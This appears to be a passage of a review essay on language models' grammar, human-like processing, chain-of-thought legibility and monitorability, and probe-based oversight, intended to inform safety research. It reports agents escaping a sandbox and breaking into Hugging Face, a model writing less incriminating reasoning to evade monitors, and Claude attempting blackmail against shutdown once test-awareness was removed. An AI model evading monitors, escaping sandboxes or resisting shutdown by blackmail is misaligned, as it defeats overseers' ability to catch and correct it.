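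*Holmes* (Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues, 2024) compared 59 models by what linear probes could read from their last layer. Its 208 datasets cover word forms, syntax, meaning, reasoning and the structure of longer texts. It ranks models by winning rate, the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins. In the Pythia family, winning rates rose with size, from about 20% to 60%. Scores for word forms and syntax jumped once models passed about half a billion parameters and then grew slowly.

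Architecture mattered here too. Among models with up to 220 million parameters, bidirectional ones like BERT had a winning rate of 52%, compared with 21% for left-to-right ones. Even the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 did not match BERT on the parts of speech of very common words. The benchmark may exaggerate this gap because it uses only the last layer, and probes usually work best on middle layers.

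Waldis and colleagues also compared 11 instruction-tuned models with their base models. Tuning raised the winning rate by an average of 10% for word forms and 5% for syntax, but lowered it by 3% for meaning. The effects varied widely, from −8% to +41% for word forms. Developers tune models to follow instructions, so any change in the grammar's readability is a side effect.

The most direct evidence on selecting models by score comes from a comparison with the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models on tasks such as MMLU. The leaderboard ranking and the syntax ranking had a Kendall's τ of roughly 0.55. This means that, of two randomly chosen models, the one higher on the leaderboard would have more readable syntax about 78% of the time. This result concerns what the models encode, and Agarwal and colleagues found that readable trees predicted little about grammatical behaviour.

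### Why both findings can be true

A simple model shows how perplexity can track grammar across all models and still be almost useless for choosing between similar ones. Suppose a grammar score depends partly on log perplexity and partly on everything else, such as the architecture, the tokens and the random seed. If perplexity accounts for a standard deviation of A points among the models and everything else for B points, the correlation is

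r = A / √(A² + B²)

Suppose B is 4 points. Among models of very different sizes, perplexity might account for 8 points, which gives r = 0.89. Among candidates whose perplexities are within a few per cent of each other, it might account for only 0.5 points, which gives r = 0.12. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the model with the lower perplexity has the better grammar in 85% of pairs in the first group and 54% in the second.

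These numbers are invented, but the pattern matches the studies. Replacing a small model with one trained on a hundred times more text will probably improve grammar. But picking the run with the lowest loss from ten similar ones is close to picking at random for grammar, partly because hard agreement cases barely affect perplexity. The published comparisons also cover only models much smaller than today's largest, so they don't show whether the broad gains continue.

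### Predicting how people read

Grammar tests compare a model with what linguists consider correct. Researchers can also test whether a model is human-like by comparing it with people as they read. Readers generally spend longer on words they did not expect. If a model's word probabilities match readers' expectations, its surprisal should help predict how long they spend on each word. A word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and one with a probability of 1/64 has 6, so a reader should on average spend longer on the second.

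Psychometric predictive power measures how much this helps. Researchers fit one regression that predicts reading times from simple properties of the words, such as length and frequency, and a second that also includes the model's surprisal. The measure is the difference in log-likelihood, which shows how much more probable the second regression makes the observed times:

ΔLL = LL(simple properties + surprisal) − LL(simple properties)

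If adding surprisal reduces the typical error from 50 to 49 milliseconds, and the errors follow a normal distribution, the gain is ln(50/49), or about 0.02 per word.

Using this measure, Wilcox and colleagues compared more than two dozen models on three sets of reading times. Models with lower perplexity generally fit the reading times better. After accounting for perplexity, however, they found no significant relationship between this fit and scores on Hu and colleagues' syntax tests (p > 0.26 for all three sets). On one set, 5-gram models trained on little text did better than neural models with half their perplexity, even though 5-gram models score near chance on the syntax tests. A model can therefore predict human reading times fairly well with hardly any grammar.

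Later research found that the benefit of lower perplexity reverses in larger models, whose surprisal predicts human reading times less well as perplexity falls. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal in Reading Chinese* (2026) reviews proposed explanations, including that large models predict rare words and names too well. After enough training text, a model may assign a fairly high probability to an unusual surname that would still slow most readers down. The reversal also appears when researchers keep the test passages out of the training data, so leakage is not the cause. According to *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026), frequency alone can explain much of the effect of surprisal on reading times, which is a reason not to treat the reversal as a decline in grammar.

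### A peak early in training

The same reversal can happen within a single training run. In earlier research, Pythia models' fit to reading times improved until about 2 billion tokens and then worsened, while perplexity kept falling. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, suspected that the reversal was due to a phase transition, a short period in which specialised attention heads appear, rather than anything special about 2 billion tokens.

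Aoyama and Wilcox looked for syntactic heads, like those that Chen and colleagues had suppressed in BERT, and for induction heads, which copy from earlier text. If "Carlos Lori" appeared earlier in a text and "Carlos" comes up again, an induction head attends to "Lori" and makes it more probable as the next word. To detect induction heads, they showed each model a random sequence of 50 tokens twice and measured how strongly each head attended to the token that had come next the first time.

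They used Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, because few other developers release versions saved so early in training. They also trained GPT-2 models with zero, one or two layers on up to 10 billion tokens. The reading times came from four English datasets. Dundee, Provo and MECO record eye movements, and in Natural Stories, readers pressed a key to see each word.

In the first experiment, Aoyama and Wilcox compared when the specialised heads appeared with when the fit to reading times peaked. Changing the number of examples per training step changed how much text a model had seen by the time the heads appeared. The peak moved with this transition over three orders of magnitude, which is evidence against a fixed limit of 2 billion tokens. The fit of the model with no layers, and therefore no attention heads, did not decline at the point where the one- and two-layer models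 began to get worse. MECO was the only collection whose peaks did not line up with the transition. Aoyama and Wilcox mention known errors in it, including misaligned and repeated words, but do not show that these errors caused the mismatch.

In the second experiment, they switched off one attention head at a time. If the specialised heads were worsening the fit, removing them should improve it more than removing other heads. In the smallest Pythia model after 2 billion tokens, the more a head behaved like an induction head, the more its removal improved the fit to the Dundee data, with a correlation of 0.7 over 48 heads.

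The pattern did not hold across 200 such comparisons of models, checkpoints and reading data. In the GPT-2 models, removing syntactic heads tended to help and removing induction heads tended to hurt. In the Pythia models the effects were generally reversed, and Aoyama and Wilcox could not explain why. More than half the checkpoints showed no significant correlation, and they report that none remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. That is hard to reconcile with a correlation of 0.7 over 48 heads, which by the standard formula should easily survive the correction. The reversal between the two model families is a better reason than the lack of significance to conclude that no particular kind of head is responsible.

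In the third experiment, Aoyama and Wilcox prevented the heads from forming by training two-layer GPT-2 models with a penalty either on attention between syntactically linked words or on copying. Penalising syntactic attention tended to improve the final fit to reading times. On Natural Stories, the ordinary model's fit got worse after the transition, while the penalised models levelled off or, with the stronger penalty, kept improving. On Dundee, the penalised models were worse around the transition but declined less and finished ahead. The copying penalty had mixed results, worsening the fit to MECO at both strengths and to Natural Stories at the weaker one.

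Aoyama and Wilcox conclude that the transition changes what the model learns afterwards, perhaps by allowing it to memorise rare words. The evidence is only suggestive, because the models were tiny and many penalised ones still declined, though less. The models also went through the same 1-billion-token sample about ten times, which could itself encourage memorisation.

Penalizing syntactic attention made the models better at predicting how people read but worse at choosing grammatical sentences, as measured by BLiMP. It also reduced the attention patterns that a researcher could match to a dependency tree.

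Surprisal may also miss some of what a model shares with readers. *Probing for Reading Times* (2026) predicted eye movements in five languages from the hidden states of GPT-2 and a related multilingual model. Early layers predicted the first moments of looking at a word better than surprisal did, but surprisal better predicted total reading time.

### Comparing hidden states with the brain

Other researchers compare models with brain activity. They record activity while people listen to or read a text, run a model on the same text, and fit a regression that predicts the activity from the model's hidden states. In *From Language to Cognition* (2025), AlKhamissi and colleagues scored models by the correlation between predicted and observed activity for a story not used to fit the regression. They tested 34 checkpoints from training runs of about 300 billion tokens, in eight model sizes, and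 focused on the language network, the brain areas that specialise in understanding and producing language.

They separate formal competence, which covers the rules and patterns of a language, from functional competence, such as reasoning and knowledge of the world. The match with the brain followed formal competence more closely than functional competence. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) summarises their results as brain scores rising first, then formal competence, then functional competence. In its own results, models became better at predicting the left hemisphere than the right at around 10 billion tokens, at the same time as their formal competence rose.

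*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) tested the connection by training models to lose their match with brain recordings while keeping their ability to model language. These models did worse on linguistic tasks than control versions that kept the match, in multiple combinations of models and datasets. This is stronger evidence than a shared timeline, although removing whatever predicts brain activity could also remove other useful information.

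In Aoyama and Wilcox's models, better grammar was associated with a worse fit to people's reading times, but in the brain studies it was associated with a better match to brain data. Calling a model "human-like" is therefore too vague without naming the measure.

### Human-like and interpretable are different properties

None of these measures shows whether anyone can read a model's grammar. Human-like grammar can be unreadable, since nobody can trace how the human brain makes a verb agree with "key". A 5-gram model is easy to read because it is a table of word counts, and it predicts reading times surprisingly well, but it contains no subjects or clauses to find. A high brain score has the same limitation as a successful probe, and it doesn't even show what information the hidden states share with the brain.

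A more modest connection is that researchers know what to look for if a model makes the same grammatical distinctions as people. They could trace agreement through Gemma because they already knew that the subject's number should matter. Human-like behaviour helps them choose experiments, but they still need interventions to show whether the model works that way inside. Researchers have less to guide them where a model outdoes people, as with rare words, because no theory of human language describes what it has learned.

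## Reasoning models: what reward for correct answers does to written reasoning

Pretraining keeps a model close to ordinary language, since even a wrong verb ending raises the loss slightly. Developers then train reasoning models further, rewarding them for correct answers regardless of how they word the chain of thought they write before answering. The chain of thought is the only part of a model's working that people can read without a probe, so it matters whether it stays in language they understand.

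### One reward for thousands of words

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes the procedure. The company started from a pretrained model and gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a program can check. For each problem, the model writes 16 attempts, and each attempt receives

reward = accuracy + format

Accuracy depends on whether the final answer is right or the code passes its tests. Format depends on whether the model puts its reasoning between two markers. The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, then compares each attempt with the others at the same problem:

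Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

If Aᵢ is positive, training makes the whole attempt more probable, and if it is negative, less probable.

Suppose all 16 attempts have the right format, so that this part of the reward cancels out, and 4 of them reach the right answer. With a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The correct attempts all score the same, even if one is in grammatical English, another mixes English with Chinese and a third leaves out half its verbs. All the tokens in an attempt share its score, whereas in pretraining each token has its own term in the loss. An attempt could run to 32,768 tokens, and later in training to 65,536.

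One part of the algorithm does restrain the wording. It penalises the model for moving away from an earlier version of itself, the reference model. If ρ is the attempt's probability under the reference model divided by its probability now, the penalty is

β (ρ − ln ρ − 1)

DeepSeek set β to 0.001. For an attempt that has become twice as probable, ρ is 0.5 and the penalty is about 0.0002, which is tiny compared with a score of 1.73. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model every 400 steps of a 10,400-step run, so nothing kept the model close to its pretrained version for long.

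Ordinary language can still remain after this training because the model starts out writing the way people do, and the algorithm can only strengthen attempts the model already produces. But the reward reinforces ordinary language only where it helps the model reach the correct answer.

### What readability cost DeepSeek

DeepSeek called the resulting model R1-Zero. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its attempts grew longer, and it began to go back over its steps, often with the word "wait". Its reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese within a single chain of thought. DeepSeek suggests that the model mixed languages because its pretraining text was mostly in those two. The company had skipped the usual stage of imitating human-written solutions because it suspected that human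 patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover.

For the version intended for users, DeepSeek-R1, the company went back to the pretrained model and first trained it on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. It then added a term to the reward:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the chain of thought

If 30 of the 200 words in a chain of thought about an English question are Chinese, the language reward is 0.85 instead of 1. This difference is small compared with the reward for a correct answer, but it can still have a large effect on the scores because the algorithm divides by the standard deviation of the rewards for attempts at the same problem. If all 16 attempts are correct and half of them contain 15% Chinese, the all-English attempts score +1 and the others score −1. The language reward therefore has the most influence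 on problems the model can already solve.

DeepSeek reports that the term caused "a slight degradation in the model's performance", but kept the term because people prefer reasoning they can read. The table shows how accuracy changed over the stages of training. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, and CNMO is a Chinese mathematics competition.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | CNMO 2024 |
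|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero (reward only) | 77.9% | 75.8% | 88.1% |
| R1 after imitating readable examples | 59.0% | 66.1% | 58.0% |
| R1 after reward training with the language term | 74.0% | 70.7% | 73.9% |
| Final R1 | 79.8% | 71.5% | 78.8% |

The "slight degradation" is better evidence of how readability affects performance, since it comes from experiments on the language term itself. DeepSeek attributes the low scores in the second row to the small number of examples, and the later stages changed several things at once, so the differences between rows do not measure that effect.

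The language-consistency reward counts words in the target language but does not measure how they fit together. "Cabinets the to key rusts the" contains only English words, so it would receive the full reward. If R1's English reasoning is grammatical, the grammar presumably comes from pretraining and from the readable examples used in fine-tuning.

Reasoning can also become ungrammatical while remaining readable English. A reader's comment on *OpenAI: Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes an OpenAI model that drops words such as "the" and "is": "So we need implement analyze polynomial completely? Many details. Hard." The first sentence lacks a "to" and would be the ungrammatical one in a minimal pair, but a programmer could follow it. The commenter thinks the model had learned to save space. One quotation doesn't show how common this is.

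### Scoring legibility

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) scored the legibility of chains of thought from 0 to 4 in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. A chain of thought gets 0 if it is gibberish or in a different language from the question, and 4 if the person who asked could follow all of it. A second score, coverage, measures whether it contains every step that person would need to reach the same answer. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assigned both scores. The researchers used difficult problems and kept only those the tested model had solved, so that confusion on a failed problem would not count as illegibility.

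| Model | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9% | 97.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3% | 95.3% |

Qwen3's legibility of 97.3% is an average score of 3.89 out of 4. If every imperfect chain lost one point, about 1 in 9 of Qwen3's chains and 1 in 31 of DeepSeek-R1's were imperfect. No chain scored below 2. The rater mostly took off points for repetitive or convoluted reasoning, although DeepSeek-R1 still switched to Chinese occasionally despite its language reward.

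These scores are good evidence that reward training had not made the reasoning of these five models unreadable, but the five did not include R1-Zero, which had the known problem. The rater is a language model, so it might follow text that a person could not. To check it, Emmons and colleagues corrupted good chains of thought by encoding them, translating them into an invented language or replacing words with nonsense. Legibility fell to between 0% and 50%, depending on the type of corruption. The rater can therefore detect gross corruption, but real models may fail in subtler ways, which Emmons and colleagues acknowledge could make their scores too high.

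### Reasoning that a weaker model can use

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested whether weaker models could use the reasoning that stronger models wrote. They collected 84,396 chains of thought from 12 open models, on mathematics, science and law-school logic problems. They gave the beginning of each chain to a small model, had it finish the problem, and repeated this with progressively longer beginnings. The main score for each of the 12 models is the small models' average accuracy over all these lengths, so a chain scores well if it helps early and keeps helping.

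GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate of the 12 models, ranked eleventh on this measure, although Gemini had rated its reasoning 99.7% legible. The model may write clear sentences but skip steps that a small model cannot fill in, which would explain both results. Its coverage score, the second lowest of the five, is consistent with this explanation.

Roytburg and colleagues report a correlation of −0.39 between models' accuracy and their usefulness to weaker models, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.42 to −0.36. They conclude that the best-performing models are among the least legible. That interval is far too narrow for a sample of only 12 models. If we rank the 12 by their overall averages, the correlation is only about −0.17, which could easily be chance. Kimi-K2-Thinking, the third most accurate model, was the most useful to weaker models, and DeepSeek-R1 was the third most useful. A trade-off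 between accuracy and legibility is possible, but these data don't establish one.

The measure helped predict how well a weak monitor could check reasoning in mathematics and logic, where each step follows from the last. It helped less with answers that depend on facts. The researchers used only problems that all the large models had solved, so these were easier than the problems Emmons and colleagues used.

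### Legible reasoning can still be unfaithful

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. Suppose a model is asked to complete "The key to the cabinets" and writes, "The subject is 'key', which is singular, so the verb is 'rusts'." This explanation is legible, grammatical and complete, but the model might have chosen the verb through an attention head and a neuron, as Gemma 2B does, and added the explanation because grammar books contain similar ones.

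Such an explanation could leave out much of what influenced the answer. The classifier that Marks and colleagues edited guessed people's professions partly from their gender. If a reasoning model did the same but wrote that a biography mentions lectures and so must describe a professor, every word could be true, and a reader would not learn that gender had influenced the guess.

Emmons and colleagues rely on the difficulty of the problem instead of measuring faithfulness, because researchers can't read the internal computation well enough to compare it with the text. A Transformer can do only a limited number of computational steps before it writes each token. If a problem needs more, the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back, so the text becomes part of the computation. On an easy problem, such as choosing "rusts", the model can work out the answer without writing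 anything, and its chain of thought may be a rationalisation. The argument therefore supports trust in written reasoning only when the model needs that reasoning to solve the problem.

### What monitors can tell from the text

A monitor, usually another language model, doesn't need a faithful account of everything. It needs enough information to detect particular kinds of behaviour, such as cheating. Monitorability is how well it can do this, and *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, scores it as

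score = true positive rate × true negative rate

*Monitoring Monitorability* calls this "g-mean²". A monitor that catches 80% of the bad cases and clears 90% of the good ones scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported encouraging results at the end of 2025. Models that reason for longer tend to be easier to monitor, and reward training at the scale of the time did not seem to make models much harder to monitor. A smaller model that reasons at length can match a larger one that reasons briefly and be easier to monitor, but it needs more computation, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". On some tasks that models could do with less reasoning, however, their chains of thought got shorter during training and monitorability fell, a warning sign that the averages hid.

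Researchers from several companies and institutes had already warned that readable reasoning might not last. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called it a "new and fragile opportunity". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warned in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that technical and commercial pressures could end it. The brief recommends that developers treat monitorability as a key metric when they decide how to build and release models.

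### The decline with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and stated in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. The accompanying system card calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

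According to the overview, the evidence that models like Astra could evade monitors comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to try. In other tests, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol, and OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text. But the system card passage quoted in *Astra Is Hard To Monitor* also describes a decline on OpenAI's standard evaluations, which include conditions with no incentive to evade. The decline does not imply that Astra's sentences have become ungrammatical, since a chain of thought in perfect English can be hard to monitor because of what it omits.

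Reward may not be the main cause of sparser written reasoning. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* explains that OpenAI changed its architecture so that models can compute for longer before writing each token. More of the reasoning can then take place in hidden states, which leaves less of it in the text. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) identifies the design as a looped Transformer, which passes its hidden states through the same layers repeatedly. Several safety experts told Fortune they worried less about Astra than about other companies extending the design until nobody could follow a model's reasoning.

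In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Jakub Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI measured how well models reason without a chain of thought and how well they can control what they write in one. Some architectural changes and lower perplexity after pretraining improved reasoning without a chain of thought. Reward training and training on text from other models could increase control over what the chain of thought contains. Pachocki and colleagues describe both measures as imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expect more capable models to be harder to monitor.

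The finding about perplexity complicates the hope that models will become more readable as engineering metrics improve. Across a wide range of models, lower perplexity goes with better grammar. In this finding, it also goes with less need to write the reasoning down, so Emmons and colleagues' argument applies to fewer problems.

Monitoring still works in many cases. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity through an expanded monitoring system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face's systems. The system combines probes of the agents' internal states with models that read their reasoning and tool use,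 so the alarm can't be attributed to the written reasoning alone.

### Keeping the chain of thought away from graders

Developers could try to make models easier to monitor by rewarding the right sort of chain of thought, but the model may learn to write what the grader rewards. Suppose a model passes a test by cheating in two attempts and admits it in the reasoning of only one. If a grader reads the reasoning and marks down the admission, that attempt gets the lower score, and training makes admissions rarer, though the cheating may continue.

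OpenAI therefore tries to hide the chain of thought from its graders, the language models that score transcripts during reward training. In some training runs, the graders had access to it anyway. OpenAI's analysis found that this did not damage monitorability, and *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, from the independent safety organisation Redwood Research, mostly supports that finding. DeepSeek, by contrast, chose to have R1's reward model for harmlessness score the reasoning as well as the final summary, while the one for helpfulness scored only the summary.

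OpenAI now evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company has also published many of its tests so that other developers can report comparable results, and has added scores to the system cards of older models.

A newer proposal rewards the chain of thought without a grader that judges its content. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards chains of thought for being informative about the model's own output. The quantity is mutual information, the amount by which reading the chain C reduces uncertainty about the output Y:

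I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

If a model is equally likely to give a safe or an unsafe response, the uncertainty is 1 bit. If a reader of the chain of thought can predict the response with 90% confidence, 0.47 bits remain, so the chain provides 0.53 bits of information about the response.

The researchers tried this on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, one through compression, another through training against a monitor and the third through training on synthetic documents. Monitorability improved in all three. In models with undamaged reasoning, the extra training also helped monitors predict unsafe responses.

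Neither mutual information nor the reward for correct answers depends on whether people can read the reasoning. Replacing every word with another according to a fixed code leaves mutual information unchanged, just as rotating a model's hidden states leaves the loss unchanged. In principle, a chain of thought in a private code could score as high as one in plain English, so a developer who wants people to read the reasoning needs another way to keep it in a language they know.

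## Oversight: what internal structure must provide, and what developers measure

An overseer is anyone whose job is to catch dangerous behaviour in a model, such as a developer's safety team or an outside auditor. Overseers who can't rely on the reasoning a model writes down can examine its hidden states, which exist whether or not it writes any. They want to know whether the model is deceiving a user or helping one to build a weapon, and rarely care whether it has identified "key" as the subject of "rusts".

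### What an alarm has to do

A monitor of hidden states must detect a property that matters, even in conversations unlike the examples it learned from. It must keep working after the developer trains the model further, and the people who rely on it must know how often it is wrong.

The error rate matters so much because dangerous behaviour is rare. Suppose a developer monitors a million conversations a day and the model is deceptive in 100 of them. A monitor that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest raises 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones. For half the alarms to be true, it could wrongly flag only about 1 in 10,500 innocent conversations. Confirming such a low rate takes a lot of data. If a monitor raised no false alarms in 30,000 innocent conversations, its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1 in 10,000, at 95% confidence.

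Researchers often instead report AUC, the probability that a random bad example gets a higher score than a random good one. Wang and colleagues used the same all-against-all comparison for grammaticality. Even with an AUC of 0.998, a threshold that wrongly flags 1 good example in 10,000 catches only about 64% of the bad ones if the scores of both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread.

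*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) warns that even a monitor with an AUC of 0.998 may have learned some difference between the two sets of examples other than malicious content, just as a model can pass a minimal pair by using a shortcut. The paper also examines whether each alarm applies to a token or a whole conversation. If a probe scores every token, wrongly flags 1 in 10,000, and makes independent errors, it will wrongly flag almost 10% of 1,000-token conversations.

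Even accurate warnings can do harm. The paper cites a monitor with an AUC of 0.94 whose warnings, when they triggered interventions, could make an AI agent succeed less often. Monitors can also become unreliable after a model update, which the paper treats as a separate problem. A probe measures one direction in one version of a model, and further training can move the information elsewhere.

### Why grammar should be the easier case

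Grammar does well by these standards. Linguists disagree about some links in a dependency tree, but hardly anyone disputes that "key" is the subject of "The key to the cabinets rusts". The Penn Treebank has tens of thousands of sentences with trees that a probe can learn from. An experimenter can also change "key" to "keys", leave everything else alone, and know which verb form should follow.

Deceptive intent is harder to define, because it isn't the same as writing false sentences. A model playing a liar in a story deceives no one, and a model may deceive by leaving out an inconvenient fact. Researchers can collect examples by telling a model to lie, but a model that lies on request may differ internally from one that lies for its own ends. Minimal pairs are also hard to construct, because the same sentence can be honest or deceptive depending on what the model has worked out about the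 truth. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that the field has no widely accepted benchmarks, and it leaves open whether explanations of mechanisms have an objective ground truth.

This suggests that the unsolved problems with grammar should worry overseers. Researchers who study grammar still can't tell from a probe's accuracy whether a model uses what the probe reads. The hand-labelled agreement circuit in Pythia accounts for only a fifth of the model's preference, and Agarwal and colleagues found that readable trees are a poor guide to grammatical behaviour. Overseers who lack agreed definitions and labelled examples should expect the same difficulties and fewer ways to notice them.

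Precise definitions don't guarantee a correct explanation either. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes small networks that researchers trained on group operations, a topic in algebra with exact rules. A 2023 study explained the algorithm the networks had learned. A 2024 study argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another, and a 2025 study found both incomplete. Each explanation fit the evidence available at the time.

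The usual reply is that a monitor needs only to detect deception, not explain it. A probe that reliably separated deceptive conversations from honest ones would be useful even if nobody knew how the model used the direction the probe read. There is some evidence that this can work. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues used hidden states to detect "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to conceal harmful behaviour from ordinary tests.

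This is a good reply as long as the monitor has been right on inputs like the ones it will face. On unfamiliar inputs, an overseer needs some reason to expect the probe to still track the behaviour, such as knowing that the model uses the direction. Without that knowledge, the overseer has to rely on wider testing, which can't cover every kind of conversation in advance.

### Plain probes beat readable features

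In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing whether readable features make better monitors. They tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, comparing ordinary linear probes, which can use every number in a hidden state, with probes on the features of sparse autoencoders.

The researchers had good reason to expect the autoencoders to help, because a probe restricted to a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in its training data. According to *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, a set of notes on the project, they tested this with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The test used kinds of jailbreak that were not in the training data, so a probe could not succeed just by recognising the old ones.

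The ordinary probes were nearly perfect, and the autoencoder probes did worse. Smith and colleagues concluded that linear probes take little compute and work very well. Partly because of this result, their team gave fundamental research on autoencoders a lower priority.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They tried autoencoders on several tasks, including finding accidental correlations and spotting poor-quality datasets, and got similar results with simpler methods. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they add that newer autoencoders reconstruct hidden states better, but that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to usefulness. Reconstruction loss therefore presents a problem similar to the one with perplexity, because interpretability researchers improve a number that is easy to measure and hope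 it tracks what they want.

These results support the reply about detection, but only for a fairly easy property. People can usually label a user's harmful intent by reading the prompt, but a model's own deceptive intent may not appear in any text. The comparison also doesn't measure one advantage of autoencoders, which is that they might turn up a feature nobody was looking for, whereas a probe can detect only what somebody has already labelled.

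### Probes as working monitors

Probes are attractive for deployed systems because they read hidden states that the model computes anyway. A linear probe on a hidden state of 8,192 numbers needs 8,192 multiplications per token, while a separate monitoring model with 8 billion parameters needs roughly a million times as many. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), about Google's Gemini models, reports that probes in earlier research reliably detected high-stakes conversations and hidden deceptive intent, often sooner and with less computation than classifiers that read the text. Researchers have since built more elaborate probes, such as ones that use attention or keep a running average over tokens. OpenAI also uses probes to monitor its agents.

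Probing a model's hidden states does not always work better than reading its output. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) tested probes for hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. In models with more than 410 million parameters, the model's confidence in its output was at least as good a warning as the probe. Steering the hidden states did not correct the errors in any of the seven models tested.

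A failed correction doesn't prove that the model ignores the information, since the researchers may have changed the wrong layer or used the wrong strength. But it repeats a pattern from the grammar experiments, in which information was easy to read but changing it had little effect. The probe's remaining advantage is that it can raise a flag before the model writes its first word, which matters if the output would be medical advice or code that runs immediately. The paper recommends using the probe alongside the model's confidence.

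*Understanding AI from the Inside* lists false positives among the unsolved problems of monitoring internal states, because legitimate reasoning can look suspicious. For example, a model that helps a bank detect fraud has to represent fraud. The review also warns that a feature can stop tracking a concept in unfamiliar text, so that the monitor fails without producing an error.

### Reading the words a model is disposed to say

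*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which needs no labelled examples. It turns a hidden state into a list of words that the state makes the model more likely to say, now or later.

The Jacobian is a table of rates. It shows how much each number in a final hidden state would change if the experimenter nudged each number in an earlier one. Gurnee and colleagues averaged this table over 1,000 texts and over all pairs of positions t and t′, where t′ is the same as t or later:

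J = average of ∂h(final layer, t′) / ∂h(current layer, t)

To read a hidden state h, they multiply it by J and then convert the result to word probabilities as the model does at its top layer:

word scores = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

W is the model's own matrix for turning hidden states into word scores. The averaging removes most of what is specific to one text, leaving words that the hidden state generally promotes.

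In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appears in the J-lens. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. The model was therefore using the "spider" direction to produce its answer, which a probe alone could not have shown.

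They call the combinations of a few such word directions the J-space. About 25 directions are typically active at once in the middle layers, and they account for less than 10% of the variation in the hidden states. To find out what depends on them, the researchers removed the ten strongest at each position and gave the model 14 tasks. Scores on two-step questions like the one about the spider fell to near zero, while those on CoLA, the test of grammatical acceptability, hardly changed. Most autoencoder features outside the J-space were low-level ones, with syntax prominent among them.

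Anthropic's research summary *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes an experiment that separates the two kinds of processing. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its J-space. When asked, the model identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language, but it continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

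This gives overseers another reason to doubt that grammar is a good guide to their problem. Verb agreement is automatic and seems to bypass the part of the model that is easiest to read in words. A plan that the model must assemble in several steps may be easier to find than the grammatical number of "key". However, Gurnee and colleagues warn that a misaligned behaviour could also bypass the J-space if the model had practised it enough. Cheating that training rewarded thousands of times might become as automatic and hard to read as agreement.

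### What the J-lens found in safety tests

Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to a well-known test in which Claude, acting as an email assistant, learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Sonnet 4.5 did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. But words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-lens while the model read the emails, and in 71% of runs it wrote that the situation was a test.

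The researchers then removed the directions for about 30 such words. The model called the situation a test in only 3% of runs, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 (7%). Its good behaviour had therefore depended partly on recognising the test. It still refused in most of the other runs, often on the grounds that blackmail is wrong.

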